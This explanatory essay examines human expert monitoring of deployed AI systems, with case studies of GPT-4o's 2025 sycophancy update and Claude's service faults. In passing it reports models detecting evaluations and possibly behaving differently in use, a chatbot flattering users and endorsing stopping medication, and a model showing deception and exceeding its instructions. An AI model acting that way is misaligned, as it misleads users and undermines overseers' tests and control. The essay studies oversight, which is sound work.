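# Human Expert Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems and the Limits to Scaling It

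## What expert monitoring is and what limits it

In expert monitoring, people check a deployed AI system using judgment based on their knowledge of that system, its task or its setting. A deployed system includes the model and the software, settings, data and people around it in real use. For a hospital's risk score, that includes the records that feed it and the nurses who act on it. Organizations often check such systems by cheaper methods, mainly automated tests, user ratings and alarms, which are good enough for many faults. These methods miss other faults, which are found because someone who knows the system well thinks it is behaving oddly. In April 2025, for example, testers of an update to OpenAI's model GPT-4o sensed a fault that the measurements missed.

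People with this kind of knowledge are scarce. They need time to acquire it, an update can make part of it obsolete, and they can read only so much in a week. Demand for them is growing, and the EU AI Act requires competent human oversight of every high-risk system. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), written for NIST, the US standards agency, draws on the views of about 200 outside experts and of staff from more than ten federal agencies. The barriers it lists include keeping human-driven monitoring in step with rapid rollouts, and hiring and training qualified people.

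### Ways of checking a deployed system

An automated evaluation is a fixed set of test inputs with a scoring rule that software applies without a human judging each answer. A developer can run thousands of inputs against every new version and compare the scores. The method tests only what its inputs and scoring rule cover. Models also vary from run to run on the same input, and Rao and colleagues note that some have detected when they were under evaluation, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently in use. A checklist for human reviewers has much the same limit. It makes a reviewer ask the listed questions every time but does not prompt any others.

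In an A/B test, some users get a new version and others the old one, and the developer compares their ratings or usage. This can expose a fault that nobody had anticipated, if users dislike it. But if they enjoy the fault, or can't tell that an answer is wrong, the worse version may score higher.

Statistical alarms track a number over time, such as an error rate or the average value of an input, and go off when it crosses a threshold. They are suited to detecting drift, a change in a system's performance because its inputs, users or surroundings have changed. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) classes this kind of anomaly detection as passive oversight because people get involved only after an alarm goes off. An accuracy alarm needs correct answers to compare with the system's outputs, but after deployment these often arrive late, cost a lot or never arrive. Many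 alarms therefore have to rely on the inputs alone, which can stay steady while the outputs go wrong.

User reports have the widest coverage (the share of outputs, or of systems, that anyone reviews), because somebody sees nearly every answer a chatbot gives. But the reports are patchy. Participants in the NIST workshops expected people to ignore pop-up surveys unless they were unhappy, and people who don't know they can report a problem won't. Users also see mostly their own cases, so it is hard for them to tell whether a failure is isolated or part of a wider problem with the system.

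People can also monitor a system by reading its outputs. In a spot check, a reviewer reads a sample of them. This doesn't require a list of faults in advance, and it gives an estimate of how common faults are if the sample is random and the reviewer is competent. Expert review works the same way, but the reviewer spends more time on each item and brings more knowledge to it. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) argue that successful error detection depends on how detectable the errors are, how well the overseer can identify them, and whether the available interventions work. They suggest dividing the work among several people, with an operator watching single outputs, a domain expert handling borderline cases, and developers tracking the system's behavior over time.

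The workshop participants raised two old reasons to doubt that more metrics could replace the expensive readers. The first is Goodhart's law, which holds that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. The second is the streetlight effect, the habit of searching where data are already at hand.

### Knowing one system well

An experienced reader of a sample of outputs relies partly on system-specific familiarity, which is knowledge of how one particular system normally behaves. This knowledge comes from working with the system and is hard to write down. The philosopher Michael Polanyi gave the classic account of such knowledge in *Tacit Knowing* (1962), where he wrote, "There are things that we know but cannot tell." For example, a cyclist keeps their balance by a pattern of muscular acts but may have no idea, or a wrong idea, of what those acts are. Polanyi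 explains that the cyclist attends to the ride while relying on the muscles, and that people can seldom describe in detail the things they rely on but don't attend to. Attending to the details directly tends to spoil the performance.

Recognition works the same way in Polanyi's account. Medical students read lists of symptoms, but they learn to see a disease at the bedside under a teacher's guidance, and a taxonomist needs years of practice to classify new insects. In one of Polanyi's examples, the spy Klaus Fuchs hesitated over photographs of a suspected accomplice and recognized the man only from a film of him walking. Something similar plausibly holds for a person who has read a thousand transcripts (the full records of what a model wrote and did during its tasks). They rely on answer length, stock phrases and the usual order of steps while attending to whether the whole transcript looks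 normal. If asked what is wrong with a new version of the model, they may only be able to say that it seems off.

A feeling that something is off can also be wrong. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman, who had studied how intuition fails, and Gary Klein, who had studied firefighters and others whose intuition works, agreed on two conditions for trusting intuition. The environment must be regular enough to offer valid cues, and the person must have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Fire commanders judging whether a building will collapse roughly meet both conditions, but stock pickers and long-range political forecasters do not, however experienced they are. In "wicked" environments, feedback misleads. An early twentieth-century physician had remarkable hunches about which patients would develop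 typhoid, but checked them by feeling the patients' tongues with unwashed hands, which spread the disease.

Experts cannot tell good hunches from bad ones by how confident they feel, because both feel alike. Skill in one task also does not carry over to related tasks. Auditors, for example, can be expert on accounts receivable and much weaker at recognizing signs of fraud.

Given these conditions, the reliability of a reviewer's intuition depends a good deal on the system under review. Someone who works with the same version of a coding tool every day, and learns within minutes whether its code ran, is much better placed to develop real skill than someone who reviews predictions about events years away. An update to the system can make a skilled reviewer's intuition unreliable overnight, because the old regularities may no longer hold, and the reviewer may feel just as certain as before.

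A large body of evidence also weighs against preferring people to formulas in general. Kahneman and Klein cite a meta-analysis of 136 studies comparing clinical judgment with mechanical prediction. Formulas did better in 63 studies, clinicians did better in 8, and 65 showed no difference. Kahneman and Klein attribute the formulas' advantage to settings with weak cues, where a formula can detect faint regularities and apply them consistently. A statistical alarm is therefore better suited than an expert to catching a fault that appears as a slight shift across ten thousand cases. The expert's advantage, if any, is in noticing a strong cue that nobody has yet thought to measure.

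### No possible test, or no test yet

The cases usually show only that the tests that were run missed a fault, not that no test could have found it.

Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could tell that an infant was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive, but at first they could not say how. Researchers used structured interviews about specific incidents to identify a range of cues, some of them new to the medical literature and a few the opposite of the signs in adults. After work with nurses at another hospital confirmed the findings, a training program taught the cues to newcomers. Kahneman and Klein, who describe this research, hold that skilled intuition always rests on cues that someone could specify, at least in principle. If they are right, a person's ability to reliably sense a certain fault is evidence that a test for it is possible.

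Polanyi would object that such lists are always incomplete and that pupils have to work out the rest by their own intelligent effort, but his objection is about teaching people, and an automated test need not use the expert's method. In a 1970 study, the psychologist Lewis Goldberg fitted a simple statistical model to the judgments of each of 29 clinicians who were diagnosing patients from personality test profiles. On new cases the models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated, because they were consistent. Building the models didn't require anyone to put the clinicians' knowledge into words, but someone had already chosen the question (psychotic or neurotic?) and the eleven scales to use. Copying an expert's judgment on a known question therefore doesn't help with a fault that nobody has asked about.

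Agents are AI systems that plan and carry out many steps with tools. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that nobody can list all of agents' possible action sequences and failures in advance, because developers build them to be flexible. They add that most deployers cannot afford to test multi-step behavior thoroughly. Even if each fault could be tested for, no finite set of tests written beforehand would cover them all. On this view, the expert matters most when a fault first appears. Afterwards somebody can often write a test for it, which frees the expert's time, at least until the system changes and the test no longer fits.

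### Depth against breadth

How should a reviewer spend those hours? A simple model helps. Let $H$ be the hours available and $t$ the time per item, so that the reviewer reads $n = H/t$ items. Let $p$ be the share of items with a fault, and $q$ the recognition rate, meaning the chance that a reviewer who looks at a faulty item sees that it is faulty. Any one item then yields a catch with probability $pq$, and the chance of catching at least one fault is

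$$1-(1-pq)^{n}.$$

For rare faults this is close to $1-e^{-pHq/t}$. The reviewer cannot choose $p$, and the hours available, $H$, are fixed, so the choice between depth and breadth depends on $q/t$, the recognition gained per unit of time. The numbers below are invented, with $H$ = 40 hours and $p$ = 1%.

| Kind of review | Time per item | Recognition rate | Items read | Chance of at least one catch |
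|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick checks | 2 minutes | 0.02 | 1,200 | about 21% |
| Deep checks | 30 minutes | 0.8 | 80 | about 47% |
| Quick checks, easier fault | 2 minutes | 0.1 | 1,200 | about 70% |
| Deep checks after 20 hours of learning the system | 30 minutes | 0.8 | 40 | about 27% |

Deep review does better than quick review here, although it covers only a fifteenth as many items. The result is fragile, because quick review does better once its recognition rate passes about 0.053, which would happen if the fault were only slightly easier to spot at a glance. Learning time also reduces deep review's advantage over the first row, and at about 25 hours that advantage is gone.

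Suppose, again with invented figures, that one expert has 160 hours a month to monitor $m$ systems, and that each system changes once a month and then takes 20 hours to relearn. The reading time for each system is $160/m - 20$ hours. With one system, the expert has 140 hours to read and an 89% chance of a catch that month. With two systems, each gets 60 hours and the chance falls to 62%. With four, each gets 20 hours and the chance is 27%, and with eight there is no reading time left. Quick checks at the original rate of 0.02 need no relearning. They match deep review at five systems, where both give about a 17% chance, and they still give 11% at eight. An expert with eight systems could skip the relearning and read with stale knowledge, but if that cut the recognition rate to 0.2, the chance would be about 8%, lower than the 11% from quick checks.

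So far the model assumes that a reviewer has an independent chance of recognizing a fault in each item, which favors breadth. If instead a reviewer either knows how to spot a certain kind of fault or does not, and $q$ is the chance that they do, reading more items helps only a reviewer who has the knowledge. Quick checks with $q$ = 0.1 then have at most a 10% chance of success, down from 70%, while deep checks fall only from 47% to 44%. Real reviewing presumably lies between these cases. The case for depth is stronger when spotting a fault depends more on knowledge that people either have or lack.

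The formula also covers only faults that are visible in a single item. If a system makes more errors for one group of people than for another, or has slowly become more flattering, each output may look acceptable by itself, so $q$ is near zero however long the reviewer examines it. Finding such a fault takes statistics or a reviewer who remembers hundreds of earlier outputs. The model treats the hours spent learning purely as overhead, but they are what allow that reviewer to detect the fault. The model also omits false alarms and whether anyone acts on the faults reviewers catch.

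### Automation bias and lost practice

The same person's recognition rate can change. Manheim and Homewood point out that an audit of logs works only if the auditing procedure can identify what happened, and that human reviewers miss failures because they lack understanding or make ordinary mistakes. Some of these mistakes are systematic, such as those caused by automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output when they should have questioned it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort or when they had more favorable attitudes toward AI.

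Expertise only partly protects reviewers from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The product was a simulation with a high error rate, so these figures do not transfer directly to clinics. As an illustration, if the deep reviewer's recognition rate fell in the same proportion as the very experienced readers' accuracy, from 0.8 to about 0.44, the 47% in the table would fall to about 30%.

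Training people about AI does not remove the problem either. The trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations or ignore them. Physicians given unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, while those given recommendations with planted errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. Because the second group's other three cases had no planted errors, its scores on the altered cases probably fell by more than the average difference. The course taught what language models can do in general, which is different from knowing the faults of one system.

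*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a short paper on process plants and flight decks, describes how automation gradually erodes the skills operators need to supervise it. Automation takes over the routine work and leaves the operator to watch the machine and step in when it fails. But the knowledge needed to step in develops only through use and feedback, and automation removes the chance to use it. Bainbridge feared that plants at the time were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. The monitoring itself is also difficult, because even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Engineers therefore add alarms, but someone must then notice when the alarms stop working.

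Mitchell and colleagues apply the argument to AI agents, citing studies of skill loss and of "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying attention to what they approve. A World Economic Forum article, *The oversight paradox* (2026), gives the hypothetical example of a lawyer who reviews AI-drafted contracts for two years instead of writing them, and raises the question of when the lawyer would lose the ability to recognize a strategic omission. Such skills will surely fade at different rates in different jobs. Bainbridge's argument also applies more to knowledge of the task than to familiarity with the system. Someone who reads an agent's transcripts every day practices reading transcripts, even as their own programming skills decline.

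That reader, too, gets little practice when faults are rare. If one item in a hundred is faulty and each takes half an hour to read, the deep reviewer in the example meets a fault about once every 50 hours, which is little feedback for building or maintaining a recognition rate of 0.8. Bainbridge suggested a short period of hands-on control in every shift, or else practice on a simulator, but conceded that nobody can simulate an unknown fault. Either remedy takes time away from reading, and supervisors may need the most practice for the systems that fail least often, because they see the fewest faults to learn from on the job.

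## GPT-4o, April 2025: testers sensed a fault that the measurements missed

On Thursday, April 24, 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and finished the next day. Chief executive Sam Altman announced that the update had improved the model's intelligence and personality. Users soon complained that ChatGPT was flattering them absurdly. When one jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday, OpenAI's staff could see that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt (the standing instructions given to a model before a conversation), and on Monday, April 28, they began moving everyone back to an earlier version, which took about a day.

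Some of the answers were dangerous. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects user reports in which ChatGPT endorsed a decision to stop taking medication and praised someone who claimed to hear radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a statement OpenAI published that week.

The two main accounts of how the update came to be released differ on what the testers said before the launch. One is OpenAI's post-mortem of May 2, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The other is a New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), which draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

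### Approval as a training signal

A sycophantic chatbot tends to please the user at the expense of honesty or the user's own interests. Flattery is the most obvious form, but OpenAI also counted validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions and reinforcing negative emotions. The Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave, already included a guideline against sycophancy. For example, the facts in an answer should not change because the user has stated an opinion.

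OpenAI shapes this kind of behavior partly through reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals cover things like correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer, and OpenAI decides how much each one counts. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and the other changes in the update together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

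A small example with invented numbers shows how that can happen without anyone touching the primary signal. Let $w$ be the weight on the thumbs signal, so that the total reward is

$$R=(1-w)\,r_{\text{primary}}+w\,r_{\text{thumbs}}.$$

Suppose a frank answer scores 0.7 on the primary signal and 0.5 on thumbs ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. If thumbs ratings have weight $w$ and the primary signal has weight $1-w$, the frank answer's total is $0.7-0.2w$ and the flattering answer's is $0.5+0.4w$, so the flattering answer scores higher once $w$ exceeds one third. Below that threshold the frank answer still scores higher, so a developer who tries a small change and sees no problem may be closer to the threshold than they realize. Similarly, OpenAI found that each candidate change looked beneficial when tested separately, but it thinks the combination may have tipped the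 model into sycophancy.

The thumbs data were also an odd thing to train on. In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, a newsletter essay, Lambert (2025) notes that people click thumbs-down in frustration, but it is less clear who regularly clicks thumbs-up, or why. Lambert suspects that OpenAI trained a reward model to predict the clicks and that this model was too easy to over-optimize. He also quotes the researcher John Schulman, who thinks sycophancy probably arises when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer. A ChatGPT user who asks about their own business plan and then rates the reply does both.

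### What each check reported

OpenAI reviewed updates in four main ways. It calls its automated evaluations "offline evaluations" and its expert spot checks "vibe checks".

| Check | What it covered | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Math, coding, chat performance, personality, general usefulness | Generally good |
| Vibe checks | How the model behaves when experts spend time with it | Some testers felt that it was slightly off |
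| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by malicious users, plus high-stakes questions such as suicide and health | Among the best of the candidate versions |
| Small A/B tests | Thumbs, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns | Users liked it and were more likely to return daily |

None of the offline evaluations OpenAI used for launches tracked sycophancy. The safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly concerned users with bad intentions, not people looking for reassurance about a bad idea. OpenAI also tested for deception and hallucination (inventing facts), but it used those tests more to track overall progress than to stop a release.

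The A/B test had a different problem. It counted thumbs-up ratings as evidence of quality, but training had already pushed the model toward answers that earn them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that engineers built many versions of the update, narrowed them to a handful by intelligence and safety scores, and compared those in A/B tests. The standout was a version that staff came to call HH. Picking the best-liked of several candidates also optimizes for being liked, so this procedure may have made a sycophantic launch more likely.

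The public turned on HH within days. The A/B metrics probably failed to predict this because they added up many small reactions, while the complaints came from the most vocal users, some of whom were deliberately trying silly ideas. Flattery may also please users at first but annoy them by the tenth answer. OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback, which fits that explanation.

OpenAI could have tested for sycophancy in April 2025. Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that its competitor Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022. OpenAI was researching mirroring and emotional reliance but had not made that work part of its launch process. In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (sjadler, 2025), Steven Adler, who once led OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, also complained that the company had not run the right tests. Even the A/B test could have exposed the fault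 if somebody had scored a sample of the answers for sycophancy instead of counting clicks. The testers had therefore sensed a fault that a known kind of test, which OpenAI had not yet adopted, could have measured.

### What the testers knew and said

OpenAI describes the people who did the vibe checks as experienced model designers who had internalized the Model Spec. They spent significant time with each new model and relied partly on judgment and taste. According to the Times, the check was run by Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, which had helped make the chatbot sound warm rather than robotic over the years. People with this experience know how the model used to sound, so they can notice a change in manner even if no single answer breaks a rule.

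According to OpenAI, some testers said the model "felt" slightly off. Sycophancy had come up in earlier discussions of GPT-4o, but the company says nobody explicitly flagged it in the hands-on testing, and some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. On this account, the testers fit Polanyi's description of people who know more than they can tell.

The employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries remembered more than a vague feeling. According to the article, a member of the Model Behavior team said that HH felt off, and the team objected that the model was too eager to prolong the conversation and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said that the team had created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy problem. Both accounts could be true if the Slack discussion never reached the formal test results, but they imply different failures.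 Testers with only a feeling would have given the people deciding on the launch little to investigate. But if they had named the fault, somebody could have scored a few hundred answers for it before release, and the company's problem was more its unwillingness to act on a stated objection than the limits of tacit knowledge.

The testers also had blind spots. Lambert thinks many people in leading labs use clever prompts or special model versions, so their experience differs from the average user's. ChatGPT's memory feature, which draws on a user's earlier conversations, made sycophancy worse in some cases, and a tester can't easily reproduce the history of someone who has confided in the chatbot for months. OpenAI also said that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, so testers who knew the model very well could still have an outdated picture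 of how people used it.

OpenAI does not say how many testers it used or how many hours they worked, so it is unclear how much such a team can monitor. It had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. This setting is close to the best case for expert monitoring, because hundreds of millions of people receive the same few versions and one team's judgment can protect all of them.

### How much weight a hunch deserves

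OpenAI's staff knew before the launch that the testers' impressions conflicted with the measurements. They considered withholding the update but released it because users who had tried it liked it. The company later called this the wrong decision.

The decision was more reasonable than it looks in hindsight. Lambert estimates that the review produced roughly a hundred or more signals, nearly all of them good. Models often feel weird, it is often hard to say why, and testers can talk themselves into either opinion. A few designers also have no special authority over what 500 million people ought to enjoy, and they may dislike a new tone partly because they helped create the old one. Users get attached too. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the less validating GPT-5 in August 2025, some complained that it was colder and said they felt they had lost a friend. Formulas have also often beaten expert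 judgment, as in the studies that Kahneman and Klein reviewed.

The software developer Simon Willison argues in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a commentary with the same title as the post-mortem, that OpenAI's biggest miss was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the vibe checks. Lambert responds to the case for measurement by arguing that, with so many things to measure, people start to believe that the measurements are complete. Lambert borrows a rule from Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos that anecdotes are usually right when they conflict with data, because the data usually measure the wrong thing. This describes the April A/B test well, but it needs more support as a general rule, and both commentators were writing after the outcome was known.

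The missing number is the false alarm rate. OpenAI has not said how often its testers felt uneasy about an update that turned out fine, and companies don't write post-mortems about those. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one update in ten has a serious behavioral fault and that testers feel uneasy about 80% of the faulty ones. If they also feel uneasy about a share $f$ of the sound ones, then

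$$P(\text{fault}\mid\text{unease})=\frac{0.1\times 0.8}{0.1\times 0.8+0.9f}.$$

If testers raise false alarms on 10% of sound updates ($f$ = 10%), their unease means a 47% chance of a serious fault. The chance falls to 18% at $f$ = 40% and 15% at $f$ = 50%. If a bad launch does five times as much harm as a needless delay, waiting is the better choice whenever the chance is above one in six. On these figures, OpenAI should have waited even if $f$ was 40%, but not if it was 50%. Good A/B results should hardly change the estimate when the suspected fault is one that users enjoy.

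Before deciding whether to release HH, the company could have taken a few days to ask the testers for the answers that bothered them and have other people rate a fresh sample. A hunch needs much less support to justify a closer look than to justify canceling a release.

The figure of 80% may be too high. OpenAI went back to a late-March update called GG, which was also sycophantic. Altman admitted on X that more than one recent update had left ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying", and Hill and Valentino-DeVries count GG among them. OpenAI kept it because going further back would have lost gains in math, science and coding. Neither account says whether the testers had objected to GG. They may have missed a milder form of the fault they sensed a month later, or they may have objected and been overruled then too. Some of the first warnings came from outside the company in March, when users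 emailed Altman and other leaders to say that they were having incredible conversations with ChatGPT and that it understood them as no person had.

### Turning the fault into a test

In the post-mortem, OpenAI promised to consider blocking a launch over behavioral problems, even when the only evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It also promised to give spot checks more weight, add sycophancy evaluations to the launch process, and sometimes let volunteers try a model in an "alpha" phase.

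OpenAI was using sycophancy evaluations by August 2025. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report published with that model, describes scoring responses to realistic conversations for sycophancy. On a fixed set of messages, GPT-4o scored 0.145 and GPT-5's fast version 0.052, where lower is better. A/B tests could now reveal the fault because OpenAI also measured sycophancy in a random sample of answers from early A/B traffic. Sycophancy was 69% less common than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paid users.

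But OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward signal in training. A model trained this way may become less sycophantic, or it may learn to avoid only the kinds of sycophancy that the score detects. Experts cited by Georgetown Law warned that the April version was an obvious case and that more skillful flattery would be harder to detect. The live traffic sample gives some protection because it doesn't rely on a fixed set of messages, but it still depends on the judgment of the person or system scoring the answers. Averages can also hide high rates on particular topics. In a 2026 analysis quoted by Willison, Anthropic found sycophancy in 38% of Claude's conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships, both exceptions to the general pattern.

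The definition was disputed within weeks. When OpenAI made GPT-5 warmer in August, it said that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy and that users would notice touches such as "Good question". Futurism's *Leave 4o Alone* objected that the company hadn't explained how praising a user's input differs from sycophancy. A test score can't settle that, because someone must first decide which praise counts as sycophancy. In October, as part of work with more than 170 mental health experts, OpenAI extended its tests to emotional reliance, one of the subjects it had left out of the launch process in April.

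The evaluations missed a stranger fault that autumn. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that users complained after the launch of GPT-5.1 that the model was oddly overfamiliar. Staff began checking for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had come across a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked them to include those words. They found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch. The researcher's hunch had led to a word count that software could run on any later model.

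The count did not explain the habit or look alarming at first. After a bigger rise with GPT-5.4, staff found that an optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but two thirds of its mentions of goblins. They then compared training outputs with and without the creatures and traced the habit to a reward signal meant to encourage that personality, which tended to score the outputs with creatures higher. OpenAI removed the signal, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and employees who tried it in the coding tool Codex noticed the goblins immediately. Nobody would have written a test for goblins beforehand, but people noticed something, a researcher guessed what to count, and the count led to a cause. The fault was mostly harmless, which makes it a fairly clean example of that sequence.

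There is less to report on the alpha phase. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) mentions feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners before release. This feedback serves a similar purpose, but partners trying out a model for their work may not be much like people who confide in a chatbot.

OpenAI has since blocked a launch over a model's behavior, canceling the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back. This is a real change from April 2025, when OpenAI mostly just tracked its deception tests. But Astra had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, according to Kanchwala (2026), in *'More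 Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, so the company had measurements to support its decision. It has not yet announced that it held back a model with good scores because its testers thought something felt off.

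## Claude, 2025 and 2026: users noticed faults before the tests did

People at OpenAI were the first to sense the fault in the GPT-4o update, but twice in less than a year, customers noticed problems with Anthropic's Claude models before the company did. They began complaining in August 2025, and again in March 2026, that Claude had become worse, while Anthropic's own tests gave little sign of it. Each time, the company eventually found three overlapping faults. Most of the detail comes from its two engineering reports, *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) and *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026). Claude Code is the company's coding agent.

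None of the six faults changed a trained model. They lay in the servers, settings and software around it.

| Fault | Began | Fixed or reversed | What users could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | August 5, 2025 | September 4–16 | Worse answers, often for a whole conversation |
| Output corruption | August 25, 2025 | September 2 | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, syntax errors in code |
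| Compiler fault | August 26, 2025 | September 4–12 | Prompts that failed once and worked the next time |
| Lower reasoning effort | March 4, 2026 | April 7 | A tool that seemed less intelligent |
| Caching bug | March 26, 2026 | April 10 | Forgetfulness, repetition, usage limits running out early |
| Length limit | April 16, 2026 | April 20 | Poorer code |

### The server faults of 2025

In August 2025 Anthropic was preparing servers that would let its model Sonnet 4 take in a million tokens (words or parts of words) at once. From August 5, about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests went to these servers by mistake and got worse answers. On August 29 a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, raised that share, and it reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server.

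A small share of requests can affect a large share of users because each user sends many. If every request independently has a chance $s$ of going astray, a user who sends $n$ requests meets the fault at least once with probability

$$1-(1-s)^n.$$

At $s$ = 0.8%, this reaches 30% after about 45 requests. A coding agent makes that many requests quickly because it usually calls the model again after each tool call, such as reading a file or running a test. One team of heavy users later counted 234,760 tool calls in 6,852 sessions, or about 34 per session. With 34 requests per session, a user would have a 24% chance of encountering the fault in one session and a 93% chance in ten.

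But the routing was "sticky", so once a request had reached the wrong server, the follow-ups tended to go there too. In the extreme case, where the system chose a server once per session and kept it, a user would have only an 8% chance of meeting the fault in ten sessions, but anyone who met it would get worse answers for an entire session. The average number of misrouted requests per user would still be about 2.7 in 340, but stickiness concentrates them on fewer people, so one developer may be badly affected while a colleague sees nothing wrong. This arithmetic can't exactly reproduce the real figure of 30%, because the routing was only partly sticky and the misrouting rate changed from day to day.

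Output corruption was easier to recognize. A faulty setting on servers with Google's TPU chips occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so a question in English might get an answer with a Thai greeting in the middle. Even one such report is hard to dismiss as a matter of taste, and software can search for stray characters. Anthropic has since added a test for them to its release process.

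The compiler fault had a longer history. To write the next token, Claude computes a probability for every candidate, and the software then draws at random from the most likely ones. Claude is too large for a single chip, so the software has to compare candidates across many chips. When the "temperature" is set to zero, the model should always choose the most likely token. In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers discovered that on TPUs this token sometimes disappeared from the list at that setting, and they wrote a workaround. In August 2025 they traced the problem to some steps handling the probabilities as 16-bit numbers and others as 32-bit numbers, so that different steps could rank different tokens first. They rewrote the code and removed the workaround, which now seemed unnecessary.

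The workaround had been hiding another fault. To save time, the software used an approximate method of finding the most likely tokens. The method was supposed to be imprecise only about unlikely candidates, but with certain model settings and batch sizes (the number of requests processed together) it returned completely wrong results. Whether the fault appeared depended on which operations had run before it, and even on whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic confirmed the fault in Haiku 3.5, a smaller model. It could not reproduce the fault on Sonnet 4, but reversed the change there as a precaution. The engineers knew this code well and had diagnosed the first problem correctly, but they did not fully understand what their own patch did.

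After Anthropic had reversed the change for Haiku 3.5, it noticed user complaints about the older Opus 3 that fitted the same pattern. In its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic credits "detailed community reports" with helping to identify and isolate the bugs.

### The product changes of 2026

The next spring's faults were in Claude Code itself. Its reasoning effort setting controls how long Claude thinks. More thinking usually improves the result, but it takes longer and uses more of the customer's allowance. Some users had found that the program seemed to freeze on the high setting. Anthropic made medium the default after internal tests showed that it slightly lowered intelligence but made waits much shorter on most tasks. Anthropic therefore knew about the loss from its tests but misjudged how much users would mind.

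Claude Code showed a dialog box about the change and later added further notices, but most users kept the new default, and some hadn't noticed the change. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, who posts as bcherny, defended the medium setting online as the best balance for most users. One person replied that they had learned of it only when the output "nosedived", and that they had lost perhaps a day of work. Another suspected that most customers do fairly simple web page work and are happy with faster answers. A default that suits most users can still be bad for experts who use the tool for the hardest work.

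The caching bug came from a change meant to save money on idle sessions. Claude Code sends the model the conversation so far with each new request, and Anthropic caches a processed copy so that the model doesn't have to start again every time. After a long pause the copy expires, and the next message is expensive. Engineers therefore had Claude Code drop the model's old reasoning once when a user resumed a session after more than an hour, to shorten that message. Because of a bug, it kept dropping all but the latest block of reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session. Claude kept working but no longer had a record of why it had made its earlier edits. The constant deletions also made the cached copies useless, which probably explains separate complaints that usage limits ran out too fast.

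Anthropic introduced the length limit with Opus 4.7, which was wordier than its predecessor. A new instruction in the system prompt limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, 100 words in a final answer. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. While investigating the complaints, engineers ran a broader set of evaluations, removing lines from the prompt to see what each one did. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. They withdrew the instruction four days after its release. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* reports that a Reddit user found brevity instructions still in the prompt afterwards.

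### Why the tests showed so little

In 2025, Anthropic tested changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks by engineers, then released them to a small group before everyone else. A rare fault barely changes an average score. If misrouted requests failed 20 percentage points more often than others (an invented figure), misrouting 0.8% of requests would lower the overall success rate by 0.16 points, and misrouting 16% would lower it by only 3.2 points. Anthropic's promise to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems also suggests that the earlier evaluations may have bypassed the faulty load balancer.

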